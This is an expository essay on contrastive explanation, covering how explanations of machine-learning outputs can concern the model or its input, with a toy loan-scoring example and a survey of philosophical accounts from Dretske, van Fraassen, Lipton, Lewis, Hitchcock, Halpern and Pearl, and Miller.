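# Contrastive Explanation, and Whether an Explanation Is About the Model or Its Input

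## Models, inputs and why-questions

A contrastive explanation tells someone why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a bank sent a loan application to a human reviewer instead of approving it immediately. Philosophers and psychologists studied such questions long before computer scientists did. Computer scientists took them up, in the field called explainable AI, because machine-learning models now produce a great many decisions and the people affected want reasons. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field to the expert systems of more than three decades earlier and attributes its revival to users' distrust of systems they could not understand. After surveying over 250 social science publications, he complained that most researchers in the field still relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

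An explanation of a model's output may describe how the model works, or it may describe only the input. The two kinds of explanation can look exactly alike.

### The parts of a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a learning algorithm has fitted to data. It takes an *input*, usually a list of numbers that describes one case, and returns an *output*. Each number in the list is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income. The function's *weights* are numbers that the learning algorithm set during training, and they determine how much each feature counts. A model that picks among several options often computes a *score* for each and returns the option with the highest score.

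Each layer of a neural network takes the vector of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new vector, called that layer's *activation*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a recursion. The activation at layer 0 is the input, the activation at layer *l* is a function of the activation at layer *l* − 1, and the activation at the last layer is the output. After training, the model's weights are fixed, but the activations change with the input. An activation therefore depends on both the model and the input, so a description of it could be mostly about the model or mostly about the input.

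### A loan application

The running example is a very small model that a bank uses to decide whether to approve an application, refer it to a human, or refuse it. The features are *standardised*, so 0 is the average across applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The applicant in this example has an income of −0.5 (somewhat below average), a repayment history of 1 (good) and a debt of 0.8 (fairly high).

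| Option | Formula for the score | This applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2 × income + history + 1 | 2 × (−0.5) + 1 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Refer to a human | history + 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Refuse | debt | 0.8 |

The highest score wins, so the model refers the case.

The bank also holds a fourth feature, postcode, coded as a number that is higher for richer areas. This applicant's value is −0.5. Postcode correlates strongly with income (0.8), but it appears in none of the three formulas, so the model does not use it.

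Real credit models are larger than this toy model, but a reader can see exactly how this one works and check any explanation of it by hand.

### Causes and interventions

Someone who asks "why" usually wants to know causes, so "cause" needs a precise definition. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation stating how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If there is meat on the grill, how much it cooks depends on the flame.

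An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it is. To calculate its effects, we replace that variable's equation with a fixed value and solve again. Suppose the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. Somebody then forces the flame to low by other means (kerosene and a match, in the encyclopedia's example). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. In this sense, one variable is a cause of another if intervening on it can change the other while the remaining variables are held fixed.

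The loan formulas are already a structural causal model. Setting income to −0.2 and leaving everything else unchanged makes the approve score 1.6, which exceeds 1.5, so the model approves. Income is therefore a cause of the output. Setting postcode to any value does not change the output.

Postcode nevertheless *predicts* the output. If the two features are linearly related, average income is 0.8 for applicants with a postcode value of 1 and −0.8 for those with a value of −1. If both groups have similar repayment histories, their approve scores differ by 3.2 on average. Someone who looked only at the bank's records would see approvals concentrated in richer areas and could easily conclude that the model was using postcode to decide.

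Joshi and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse when reading such records: whether postcode is correlated with approval, whether changing postcode changes approval, and whether a different postcode would have changed the result for this one applicant. Here the answers are yes, no and no. Evidence that settles one question does not by itself settle the next, and they complain that language model researchers regularly report correlations as though they were effects. The same distinctions apply inside a neural network, where a researcher can intervene by replacing an activation with a chosen vector and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

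All of this concerns causes *within the model*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, while admitting that it seems trivial. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, and they formally separate a person's true features from the values that enter the algorithm. Typing a higher income into the form intervenes only on the model's input, whereas getting a raise may also lead to a smaller debt or a move to another part of town. Causation can even run in the opposite direction, since an illness causes a fever, but in a diagnostic program the recorded fever is a cause of the output "ill".

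### Three true answers

The applicant now asks the bank, "Why was I referred?" Here are three replies.

An explanation about the applicant would be, "Your income is half a standard deviation below average, your repayment history is good, and your debt is fairly high." An explanation about the model would be, "The model adds twice your income to the approval score and doesn't use income in the referral score. You were referred because your referral score was 1.5 and your approval score was 1.0. With the same history and debt, you would have been approved if your income had been higher than a quarter of a standard deviation below average." An explanation about the world would be, "Borrowers with lower incomes miss repayments more often."

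If the claim about borrowers holds in the population the bank serves, all three replies are true, but for separate reasons. If the bank replaced its formula for approval with 2 × history + 1, the same applicant would score 3.0 on approval and get the loan. The reply about the model would then be false, but the other two would still be true. A clerk with the application form but no access to the model could have written the reply about the applicant, and an economist who had never heard of the bank could have written the one about the world.

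*Model Science* makes a similar distinction between focusing on the data and focusing on the model, which analysts do for different goals. Its division is not exactly the same, because it has three parts: world, data and model.

 The paper appeared in 2025 and makes the case for putting the model there.

Which reply is useful depends on what the person wants to do with it. If the bank has recorded the income wrongly, the reply about the applicant exposes the mistake. An applicant who wants a different result next time needs the reply about the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly this case: when a bank turns someone down, "the mechanism we want to explain is the particular model the bank uses". It compares this with a study of leukaemia in which biologists fit a model to gene measurements to find out which genes affect the response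 to a drug. The biologists care about the cells rather than that particular model, because many other models would fit the data about as well. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the two labels from the 2020 title to distinguish two versions of Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for an output among the features.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two goals *model audit* and *scientific inference*, and argue that researchers must not conflate them. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against a standard, whereas a scientist has to trust it, at least provisionally, to learn about something else from it.

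Their running example also shows why people conflate the two so easily. A researcher predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear model predicts 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each point above that average. If the model's assumptions hold, the 0.77 is both a weight in a formula and an estimate of how strongly the two grades go together among students. She then trains a neural network on all the available features, which predicts better, reducing the mean squared error on new students from 16.0 to 8.9. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about students. A large weight may push the predicted grade up or down, or do nothing, depending on all the other weights. People who learned to interpret models using linear ones are used to learning about the world from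 a model's weights.

The word "important" is ambiguous in the same way, so "postcode is important" can be false of the bank's model but true of its customers. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives several definitions of an unimportant feature, and a feature can meet one but not another. On the functional definition, a feature is irrelevant if changing it, with the others fixed, never changes the model's output. Postcode is irrelevant to the loan model in this sense. On the marginal statistical definition, a feature is irrelevant only if it is independent of the outcome, here whether people repay. Postcode very likely isn't, since it is correlated with income. This doesn't settle whether postcode adds any information once income, history and debt are known, or whether moving house would change anyone's repayments.

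### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We referred your case because of your debts." This is false, because with a debt of 0 the scores for approval and referral would still be 1.0 and 1.5, and the model would still refer the case. Debt would have changed the outcome only above 1.5, where the model would have refused. The explanation sounds right because the applicant's debt is above average and lenders do worry about debt.

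Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms for this. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The letter about debts is plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then writes a justification for each of a model's decisions. The generator's training rewards text that resembles what people write, and nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

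They argue that asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and raters who do not understand it can only report what sounds right. This is too strong for the loan model, since anyone with the three formulas can check the letter by arithmetic. But they need the formulas to do this, however carefully they read the letter, and nobody has formulas for a large neural network that a person can work through by hand.

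Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model relied on.

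Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and so loses something. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately attributes causality to the model. This version is easier to work with because an intervention can test it, as one did for the letter about debts.

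Faithfulness is a standard for claims about the model, though, and the reply about the applicant, "Your income is below average", makes no such claim. The standard applies only once somebody offers that reply as the reason for the referral, which nearly always happens in practice because the reply answers a "why" question. The reply about the world has a similar problem. Miller found that people are seldom satisfied with a statistical generalisation as the explanation of a particular event unless a cause comes with it. An applicant who hears that low earners miss more repayments will probably supply the cause herself by assuming that the model marked her down for her income.

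She would be right in this case, but wrong in the case of postcode. If the bank wrote "applicants from your area have lower incomes", the sentence would be true and would fit her record, but it would suggest a cause that the model does not contain. Even "low income" on a referral letter could be an entry copied from her form, a report of the term that prevented her approval, or a generalisation from lending experience. Which of these is the explanation that comes with a model's output?

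## Explaining why this happened rather than that

The question "Why was I referred?" leaves out the alternative the applicant has in mind. An applicant who expected approval wants to know why the bank referred her rather than approving her, while one who expected refusal wants to know why it referred her rather than refusing her. The *fact* is the event to be explained, here the referral. A *foil* is an alternative that did not happen and that the questioner compares with the fact. A *contrastive question* has the form "why the fact rather than the foil?" Philosophers became interested in these questions because every event has a vast number of causes, and the choice of foil seems to determine which of them belong in the answer.

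### Emphasis and alternatives

Fred Dretske opened the subject in 1972 with *Contrastive Statements*, a paper about emphasis. Stressing a different word in a sentence can bring a different alternative to mind, and the same event may then need a different explanation. Lewis (1986) gives an example in *Causal Explanation*. If someone asks why he *flew* to Brisbane, he will say that he had too little time to go by train. He won't list his reasons for wanting to be there, because he would have had them however he travelled. But if the stress falls on "Brisbane", the questioner wants those reasons, and the remark about the train doesn't help.

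People can also misunderstand each other because they have different foils in mind. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Gijsbers (2018) retells in *Reconciling contrastive and non-contrastive explanation*. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. This is a good explanation of why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

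In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) built a theory of why-questions on cases like these. His example, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question may be why Adam ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but a bad answer to the first, since a pear would have fed him too.

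Van Fraassen defines a why-question as a triple ⟨P<sub>k</sub>, X, R⟩. The *topic* P<sub>k</sub> is the proposition that states the fact to be explained. The *contrast class* X = {P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>k</sub>, …} is a set of propositions that normally contains the topic and its alternatives, and the questioner assumes that only the topic is true. The *relevance relation* R fixes what kind of reason the questioner wants. "Because A" answers the question only if A bears R to the topic and the contrast class.

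He needs the relevance relation because two people can agree on the foil and still want different explanations. Suppose a father notices that the porch light is on and asks his teenage son why. The son answers, "The switch is closed and the current is reaching the bulb." If the father wanted to hear that they are expecting company, this answer is cheeky. If they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is what he needs to know. In both cases the topic is that the light is on and the foil is that it is off.

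Speakers seldom state the contrast class, because the context usually makes it obvious. Psychologists have run experiments on which foils people assume. When the context suggests a false contrast, the listener should correct the question instead of answering it. For example, if Adam also ate the pear, nothing explains why he ate the apple rather than the pear.

### Almost anything can count as a reason

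The contrast class alone does not determine which answers are good. Hannson proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, the topic is more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. Van Fraassen points out that nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so on this test the vitamin explains the recovery even if it has no effect on colds. The test also counts a falling barometer as an explanation of the storm.

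In van Fraassen's theory, the relevance relation determines what counts as an answer, and we judge how good the answer is only afterwards. He is very permissive about what counts. If someone asks which events led a conductor to warp, he would admit even a witch's spell as a relevant kind of event, because the evaluation comes later. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he puts no restriction on the relevance relation, so that almost any truth can explain almost any fact.

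The problem is easy to reproduce from his definitions. Suppose the moon was full when Adam ate the apple, and let R be a relation that holds only between "the moon was full" and this question. Then "because the moon was full" is an answer to the question and has no competing answers.

The evaluation stage doesn't reliably rule this out. Van Fraassen gives an answer the highest marks for favouring the topic if the answer, together with a selected part of our background knowledge, implies the topic and rules out the alternatives. The selected part may include known facts as long as they do not imply the topic. Anyone who knows that Adam ate the apple and no other fruit also knows that either the moon was not full or Adam ate the apple and no other fruit. That statement does not by itself imply that he ate the apple. Together with the answer that the moon was full, it implies that he ate the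 apple and no other fruit, so that answer gets the highest marks.

Van Fraassen has a partial defence. In discussing causation, he says that context selects only among factors that science already counts as relevant, and no science connects the moon with Adam's lunch. But his formal definition of a why-question contains no such condition, and he concedes that he can say little about how we select the background knowledge for the evaluation. The objection therefore doesn't refute the contrast class, but the theory needs an independent limit on what counts as a reason. The obvious candidate is a requirement that reasons be causes.

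### Causes that make a difference

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This history is enormous. The causes of a car crash can include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, as well as the birth of the driver's grandmother. A plain why-question is a request for some of this information, without specifying which. Adding a contrast limits the request to information that would not also have applied to the foil's causal history, if the foil had happened.

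Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. If he had gone to Oxford, the Monash invitation would presumably not have been a cause. His liking for good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would have been a cause of going to any of the other places too, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than one of them.

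Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a problem with this account by considering foils that could have happened alongside the fact. Lewis could not be in Melbourne and Oxford at once, but Smith and Jones could both have contracted paresis, a brain disease that results from untreated syphilis. Suppose only Smith did, and we ask why. Smith's syphilis was a cause of his paresis but would not have been a cause of Jones's, because Jones would have needed syphilis of his own. Smith's syphilis therefore passes Lewis's test even if Jones had syphilis too, in which case it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis.

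The Melbourne and Oxford example has the same problem. If Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy his condition but would not explain why he chose Monash. Lipton also considers a version of the condition that looks at kinds of cause instead of particular causes, but this version is too strict. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the revised condition excludes the Monash invitation even when Oxford never invited him.

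Lipton's own proposal, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), is the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil), one must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, where not-Q is whatever actually happened instead of Q. The difference is that something helped to cause P, while the history of not-Q contains no "corresponding event". In the paresis case, P is Smith's paresis, Q is Jones's paresis and not-Q is Jones not getting paresis. The explanation must cite a cause of Smith's paresis that has no counterpart in Jones's history.

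Van Fraassen uses two foils for the same man in his version of the case. Smith is the mayor of his town and his mother's favourite son. His mother asks why he, rather than one of his brothers, has the disease. Smith had untreated syphilis and his brothers did not, so his syphilis satisfies the Difference Condition and is a good answer.

Now suppose that everyone at Smith's country club has had untreated syphilis, and a fellow member asks why Smith rather than anyone else at the club has paresis. Smith's illness and medical history are unchanged, and his syphilis is still a cause of his paresis. But every other member has had syphilis too, so Smith's syphilis no longer answers the question. If Smith differs from the others in some further cause, that cause is the answer. Otherwise the question has no answer, which is what van Fraassen concludes about the club.

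A drought and a lack of food reserves can both be causes of a famine in India, but which one explains the famine depends on the foil. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. It does not explain why India had a famine rather than some other country with a drought. The right explanation for that may be that the Indian government had failed to build up reserves of food.

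Lipton modelled the Difference Condition on John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, a rule for discovering causes. The method compares a case in which an effect occurs with a case in which it does not. If the cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, then it is a cause. *Inference to the Best Explanation: Is it Really Different from Mill's Methods?* argues that Lipton's principle is virtually the same as Mill's, so his theory of inference, on which we accept a hypothesis because it would best explain the evidence, reduces to ordinary reasoning from effects to causes. This is a problem for Lipton's theory of inference, but it does not undermine the Difference Condition as an account of what a contrastive explanation has to contain.

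### What corresponds to what

The weak point of the condition is the word "corresponding". Suppose Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either. That is also an absence, but it would be silly to say that he went to Monash rather than Oxford because Monash invited him and Cambridge didn't. The invitation that matters is obviously Oxford's, but Lipton admits that he has no principled account of why. There is no limit to the number of absences, and *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) is named after this difficulty.

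In other cases there seems to be nothing for an event to correspond to. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose. This is a good explanation, but there is only one thermometer, and we are not comparing it with another whose temperature stayed the same. Lipton gives a second example, from Jonathan Vogel, of a particle that is deflected by a field instead of travelling in a straight line. He also asks how to explain an event when the two histories differ in several causes, some of which have opposing effects. And he leaves open whether the absence of the event is enough, or whether the event must also be one that would have been a cause of the foil.

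His suggested repair is to treat Jones's good health as a *surrogate*, an actual outcome in another case that stands in for an alternative we cannot observe. To find out why Smith has paresis, we would ideally compare Smith as he is with Smith without paresis, but we cannot observe the latter, so we use Jones instead.

The underlying question is then a *backward counterfactual*, a question about what would have been different earlier if something later had been different. Such questions are notoriously vague. For example, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had not won the race. A foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It can specify how the fact failed to happen, for instance that Johnson lost to Christie. It can also hold fixed the part of the past that the fact's history shares with the surrogate's. The question about Smith becomes what in his past would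 have been different if he had not had paresis and his past had stayed the same wherever it resembled Jones's.

This approach handles the case of the two invitations. When we imagine Lewis going to Oxford, we hold the Monash invitation fixed because Oxford invited him too, so the Monash invitation is not part of the explanation. Lipton thinks the approach might also cover the cases of the mercury and the particle, since a backward counterfactual does not require a second thermometer.

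It raises a philosophical problem, because Lewis held that under the standard way of reading counterfactuals, the past would have been just the same if the present had been different. A different present could then follow from the same past only through a small miracle, a violation of the actual laws of nature. Lipton finds this incredible. He adds that Lewis's own account of contrasts requires the past to vary, since if Lewis had gone to Oxford, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets.

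Even if we grant Lipton all this, the repair only moves the vagueness. We hold the Monash invitation fixed because it resembles the Oxford one, but we can count the two as alike only if we have already decided that they correspond. The counterfactual is useful in the thermometer case, but for Smith and Jones, or Monash and Oxford, it relies on the judgement it was supposed to replace.

Eric Barnes (1994) approached the problem by restricting the foils. On his view, it is sensible to ask why P rather than Q only if P and Q are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. This accounts for the oddity of a question like "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than wear a red sweater?", an example from Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*. It also suggests where to look for corresponding events, namely at the same stage of the process in each case. An invitation from Oxford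 is a stage on the way to visiting Oxford, and an invitation from Cambridge is not. But processes come in broader and narrower types. If the process is Adam's deciding how to spend the afternoon, the sweater is back in the running. (Gijsbers diagnoses the oddity differently: the question makes sense only if we assume that Adam could not do both.)

A more drastic repair is to deny that Smith and Jones belong in one contrastive question. Gijsbers splits it into two: why did Smith get paresis rather than not get it, and why did Jones not get paresis rather than get it? He calls this a *contrast of parallels*, because the same generalisation answers both questions. If everyone with untreated syphilis gets paresis and nobody else does, then Smith's syphilis explains his illness and Jones's lack of it explains his health. Petri Ylikoski (2007), who thinks all explanation is contrastive, likewise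 treats a comparison between two people as very different from a contrast between two outcomes for one person.

Splitting the question does make correspondence less mysterious. The generalisation is about syphilis, so we look for syphilis in each man's history. But the explainer has to know the generalisation, and the one in the example is false because untreated syphilis does not always lead to paresis, as Gijsbers half admits in a footnote. Michael Strevens (2008), in Gijsbers's summary, relies on a causal model instead. The explainer describes the most likely way for the foil to have come about, and the actual events that conflict with this description must all be causes of the fact. The most likely route to Oxford includes an invitation from Oxford, so the relevant absence is the missing invitation from Oxford rather than the one from Cambridge. Miller's later formal version of the Difference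 Condition uses structural causal models, in which the corresponding event is a different value of the same variable.

### Whether "rather than" just means "and not"

Dennis Temple proposed in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q", so contrastive questions would need no separate treatment. On this view, to explain why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, we explain why he ate it and why he did not throw it away. Where P and Q exclude each other, explaining P mostly explains why Q did not happen, since P rules Q out.

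Lipton replies that this account makes the choice of foil irrelevant when it plainly matters. Suppose Johnson beat Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude. If Johnson does especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won. But if Williams also does especially well at altitude, it does not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. Johnson's victory excluded both of theirs, so if we only had to explain the victory and note what it excluded, any explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won.

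He also argues that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact on its own. One night he went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. If "P rather than Q" meant "P and not Q", anything that explained the contrast would also have to explain P.

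John Carroll, who defended Temple's analysis, answered that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. This is hard to accept, because a preference is only a ranking, and someone who hates contemporary plays may still prefer them to older ones that he hates more. Gijsbers (2018) gives the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

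Lipton also claims that a contrast can be *harder* to explain than the fact alone, but this claim is less secure. He says that Kate's writing a good essay may explain why she won the prize, but that explaining why she won rather than Frank requires her essay to have been better than his. Gijsbers objects in his 2011 book that if Frank also wrote a good essay, then "she wrote a good essay" doesn't explain why Kate won either. He proposes that "Why P rather than Q?" is no harder to answer than "Why P′ rather than Q′?" if P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. For example, whatever explains why someone went to *Jumpers* rather than reading a book also explains why they went rather than reading *Gravity's Rainbow* for the twenty-second time. Since "not P" is the least specific foil possible, no contrast is harder to explain than "P rather than not P".

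Christopher Hitchcock kept the idea that contrasts reduce to something simpler, without saying that Lipton's preference explains why he went out that evening. He says that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while assuming that either P or Q happened. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which. This answers the *Jumpers* argument but contradicts Temple's original claim, because explaining the contrast now allows us to assume "P or Q", while explaining "P and not Q" does not.

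### Contrasts between chance outcomes

Hitchcock's analysis matters most for events that happen by chance. Suppose an atom of radon-222, which has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days, decays in that time. Lewis holds that we can explain why it decayed, since even a chance event has a causal history. But he thinks we can't explain why it decayed rather than survived, because its history would have been the same either way. He says this holds whatever the probabilities, so it would still hold if the chance of decay had been 99%.

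Hitchcock works with probabilities instead. On the account that Gijsbers reports, A is relevant to P, given background knowledge B, if the probability of P given A and B differs from the probability of P given B alone. For the contrast with Q, we add "P or Q" to the background:

Pr(P | A, B, P or Q) ≠ Pr(P | B, P or Q)

A contrastive explanation doesn't require the outcome to be certain. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock uses a probabilistic theory to cover both explanations and ordinary causal claims. He first notes that the literatures on stress in causal claims and in explanations had hardly overlapped.

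An example of van Fraassen's shows how this works, although he devised it for his own theory. There are a thousand possible outcomes, and outcome 1 is the one that happens. Before we learn A, outcomes 1 to 10 have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After we learn A, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.090, and the other 999 share the rest equally, at about 0.0009 each.

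Learning A made outcome 1 slightly less probable. But given that either outcome 1 or outcome 2 happened, learning A raises the probability that it was outcome 1 from 0.5 to 0.99, so A is a good reason why outcome 1 happened rather than outcome 2. Outcome 11 was very unlikely from the start. Given that either outcome 1 or outcome 11 happened, learning A lowers the probability that it was outcome 1 from 0.9999 to 0.99, so A doesn't help explain why outcome 1 happened rather than outcome 11. The usefulness of the answer depends on the foil here too, even though no outcome is certain.

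Lewis and Hitchcock disagree about some cases. A radon atom is far more likely to decay than an atom of a stable element, so Hitchcock's test allows being radon as a reason why the atom decayed rather than not. Lewis would reject this reason, since the atom would have been radon either way. His standard is right for somebody who wants to know what made the difference between the two outcomes, but it seems too strict for most other purposes. If untreated syphilis leads to paresis only by chance, a doctor following his standard could not say that syphilis is why Smith has paresis rather than being well.

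### Whether every why-question has a foil

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel went further than saying that many why-questions are contrastive. They held that all of them are. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can stand for several contrastive questions.
2. A good answer to one of them can be a bad answer to another.
3. If two questions have different good answers, they ask for explanations of different things.
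4. So "Adam ate the apple" does not on its own specify anything to explain. It does so only together with a contrast class.
5. What goes for this question goes for every why-question.

The first two premises are hard to deny after the examples above, but the third is less obvious. Lewis compares explaining an event with telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. Two people may want to know about different lines, and what satisfies one may be useless to the other, but they are asking about the same network. Similarly, the priest and Sutton could be interested in different parts of a single causal history. If so, Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, but not the part the priest cared about.

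The fifth premise generalises from examples, and its critics have looked for exceptions. Paul Humphreys suggested that someone might want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. This exception is not very convincing, since the other colours are an obvious contrast class. Gijsbers imagines a purer case, in which someone asks why there is a green flame here and refuses every foil offered, whether another colour, another green object or no flame.

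A defender of contrasts can always add "rather than there not being a green flame here". David-Hillel Ruben called this sort of addition a "tedious pleonasm", and he has a point, because a foil is supposed to narrow the question and "not P" does not. The addition may also cause a problem, since Lewis thinks that "Why did the atom decay?" has an answer but "Why did it decay rather than not?" does not. Anyone who holds that every why-question is contrastive, and so treats these two questions as the same, has to reject Lewis's treatment of chance. Hitchcock's seems the natural replacement.

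Gijsbers defended the universal claim in 2011, largely because it allows a single treatment of all explanations. By 2018 he thought the dispute was about the meaning of a word. A full explanation of P would cover every way in which P might have failed to happen, and each contrastive explanation is part of it. Nobody ever gives a full explanation, but nobody fully answers a contrastive question either. If a colleague falls past your third-floor window and you ask why he is out there rather than safely inside, the list of differences that mattered is endless, and it includes the non-existence of angels who might have caught him. If partial answers are good enough for contrastive questions, they are good enough for plain ones.

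This seems right about the word "explanation", but it doesn't weaken the practical case for stating a foil. Lipton imagines that his car is belching thick black smoke and that God gives him a complete list of laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. The list may not help him much, because many of the conditions on it, such as fuel reaching the engine, also cause the car to run normally. If he removed one of those, he might only stop the engine. To repair the car, he needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally.

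## Finding the factors that separate one output from another

Anyone who has a machine-learning model can change its input and run it again. Contrastive questions about models are therefore unusually easy to answer, once someone has defined exactly what "why this rather than that?" means.

### What the asker already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as an *actual cause* that the asker did not already know about. A setting of some variables, such as "debt = 0.8", is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, some other setting would have prevented the outcome, and every part of the setting is needed.

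The test also lets us change other variables at the same time, within limits. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Without the first arsonist's match, the forest would have burned anyway. But if we imagine that the second arsonist never dropped his match, the forest burns only if the first arsonist drops his, so the first match counts as a cause.

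In the loan example, income, history and debt all count as causes of the referral under this test, because a higher income would have led to approval, and a worse history or a much larger debt would have led to refusal. But the letter that gave her debts as the reason didn't answer the applicant's question, which was why the bank hadn't approved her. The definition of a cause doesn't include a foil, so it can't distinguish that question from why the bank didn't refuse her.

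To get from causes to explanations, Halpern and Pearl represent the asker's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible. A statement E then explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation she considers possible, so she takes it as established.
2. In each of those situations where E is true, E is a cause of the outcome.
3. No part of E would do the job alone.
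4. She considers it possible that E is true and also possible that E is false.

The last condition excludes oxygen as an explanation of a forest fire for anyone who knows oxygen was present. It also means that nothing can be explained to someone who knows all the relevant facts.

People often accept less than this. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" does not strictly explain why Victoria is tanned, because the islands may have been cloudy and she may have tanned at a salon. If the asker thinks there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, Halpern and Pearl call the statement a *partial explanation* with a goodness of 0.9.

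Another example comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If someone understands what asbestos does to lungs but doesn't know where he worked, they need to hear that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, which is a piece of the causal model. The general version of the definition allows explanations to include such pieces.

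Whether a good explanation is about the model or the input depends partly on who is asking. The loan applicant filled in the form herself and knows what she earns, so the bank's explanation has to include something about the formulas. An engineer who wrote the formulas but never saw the form needs to be told only the applicant's income.

One of Halpern and Pearl's examples already involves a foil. After heavy rain in April, there were electrical storms in May and June, and the forest burned in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. They conclude that the rain did not cause the fire, but did cause it to happen in June rather than May. They get this result by giving the fire variable three values: no fire, fire in May and fire in June. This works, but whoever builds the model has to foresee the contrast.

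### Foils and surrogates

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation*, which shares its main title with Lipton's paper, makes the contrast part of the definition and formalises Lipton's Difference Condition. Its example is a program that classifies arthropods using a table of features. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. If the features match no row of the table, the program outputs "unknown".

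The answer to "why bee rather than fly?" is a pair of settings for the same variables, one from the actual case and one from an imagined case in which the foil occurs. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a *contrastive cause* under these conditions:

- X = x is at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not occur.
- In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
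- The two settings have nothing in common.
- X is as large as the other conditions permit.

For the bee, this gives ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Having six legs is also a cause of the output "bee", but flies have six legs too, so it is not part of the explanation. Miller points out that someone who knew only the number of wings could still give a satisfactory answer. He also gives a theorem that the foil occurs if we set all the cited variables to their foil values together. We have to change them together because a bee without its stinger still has four wings, so the program would classify it as "unknown".

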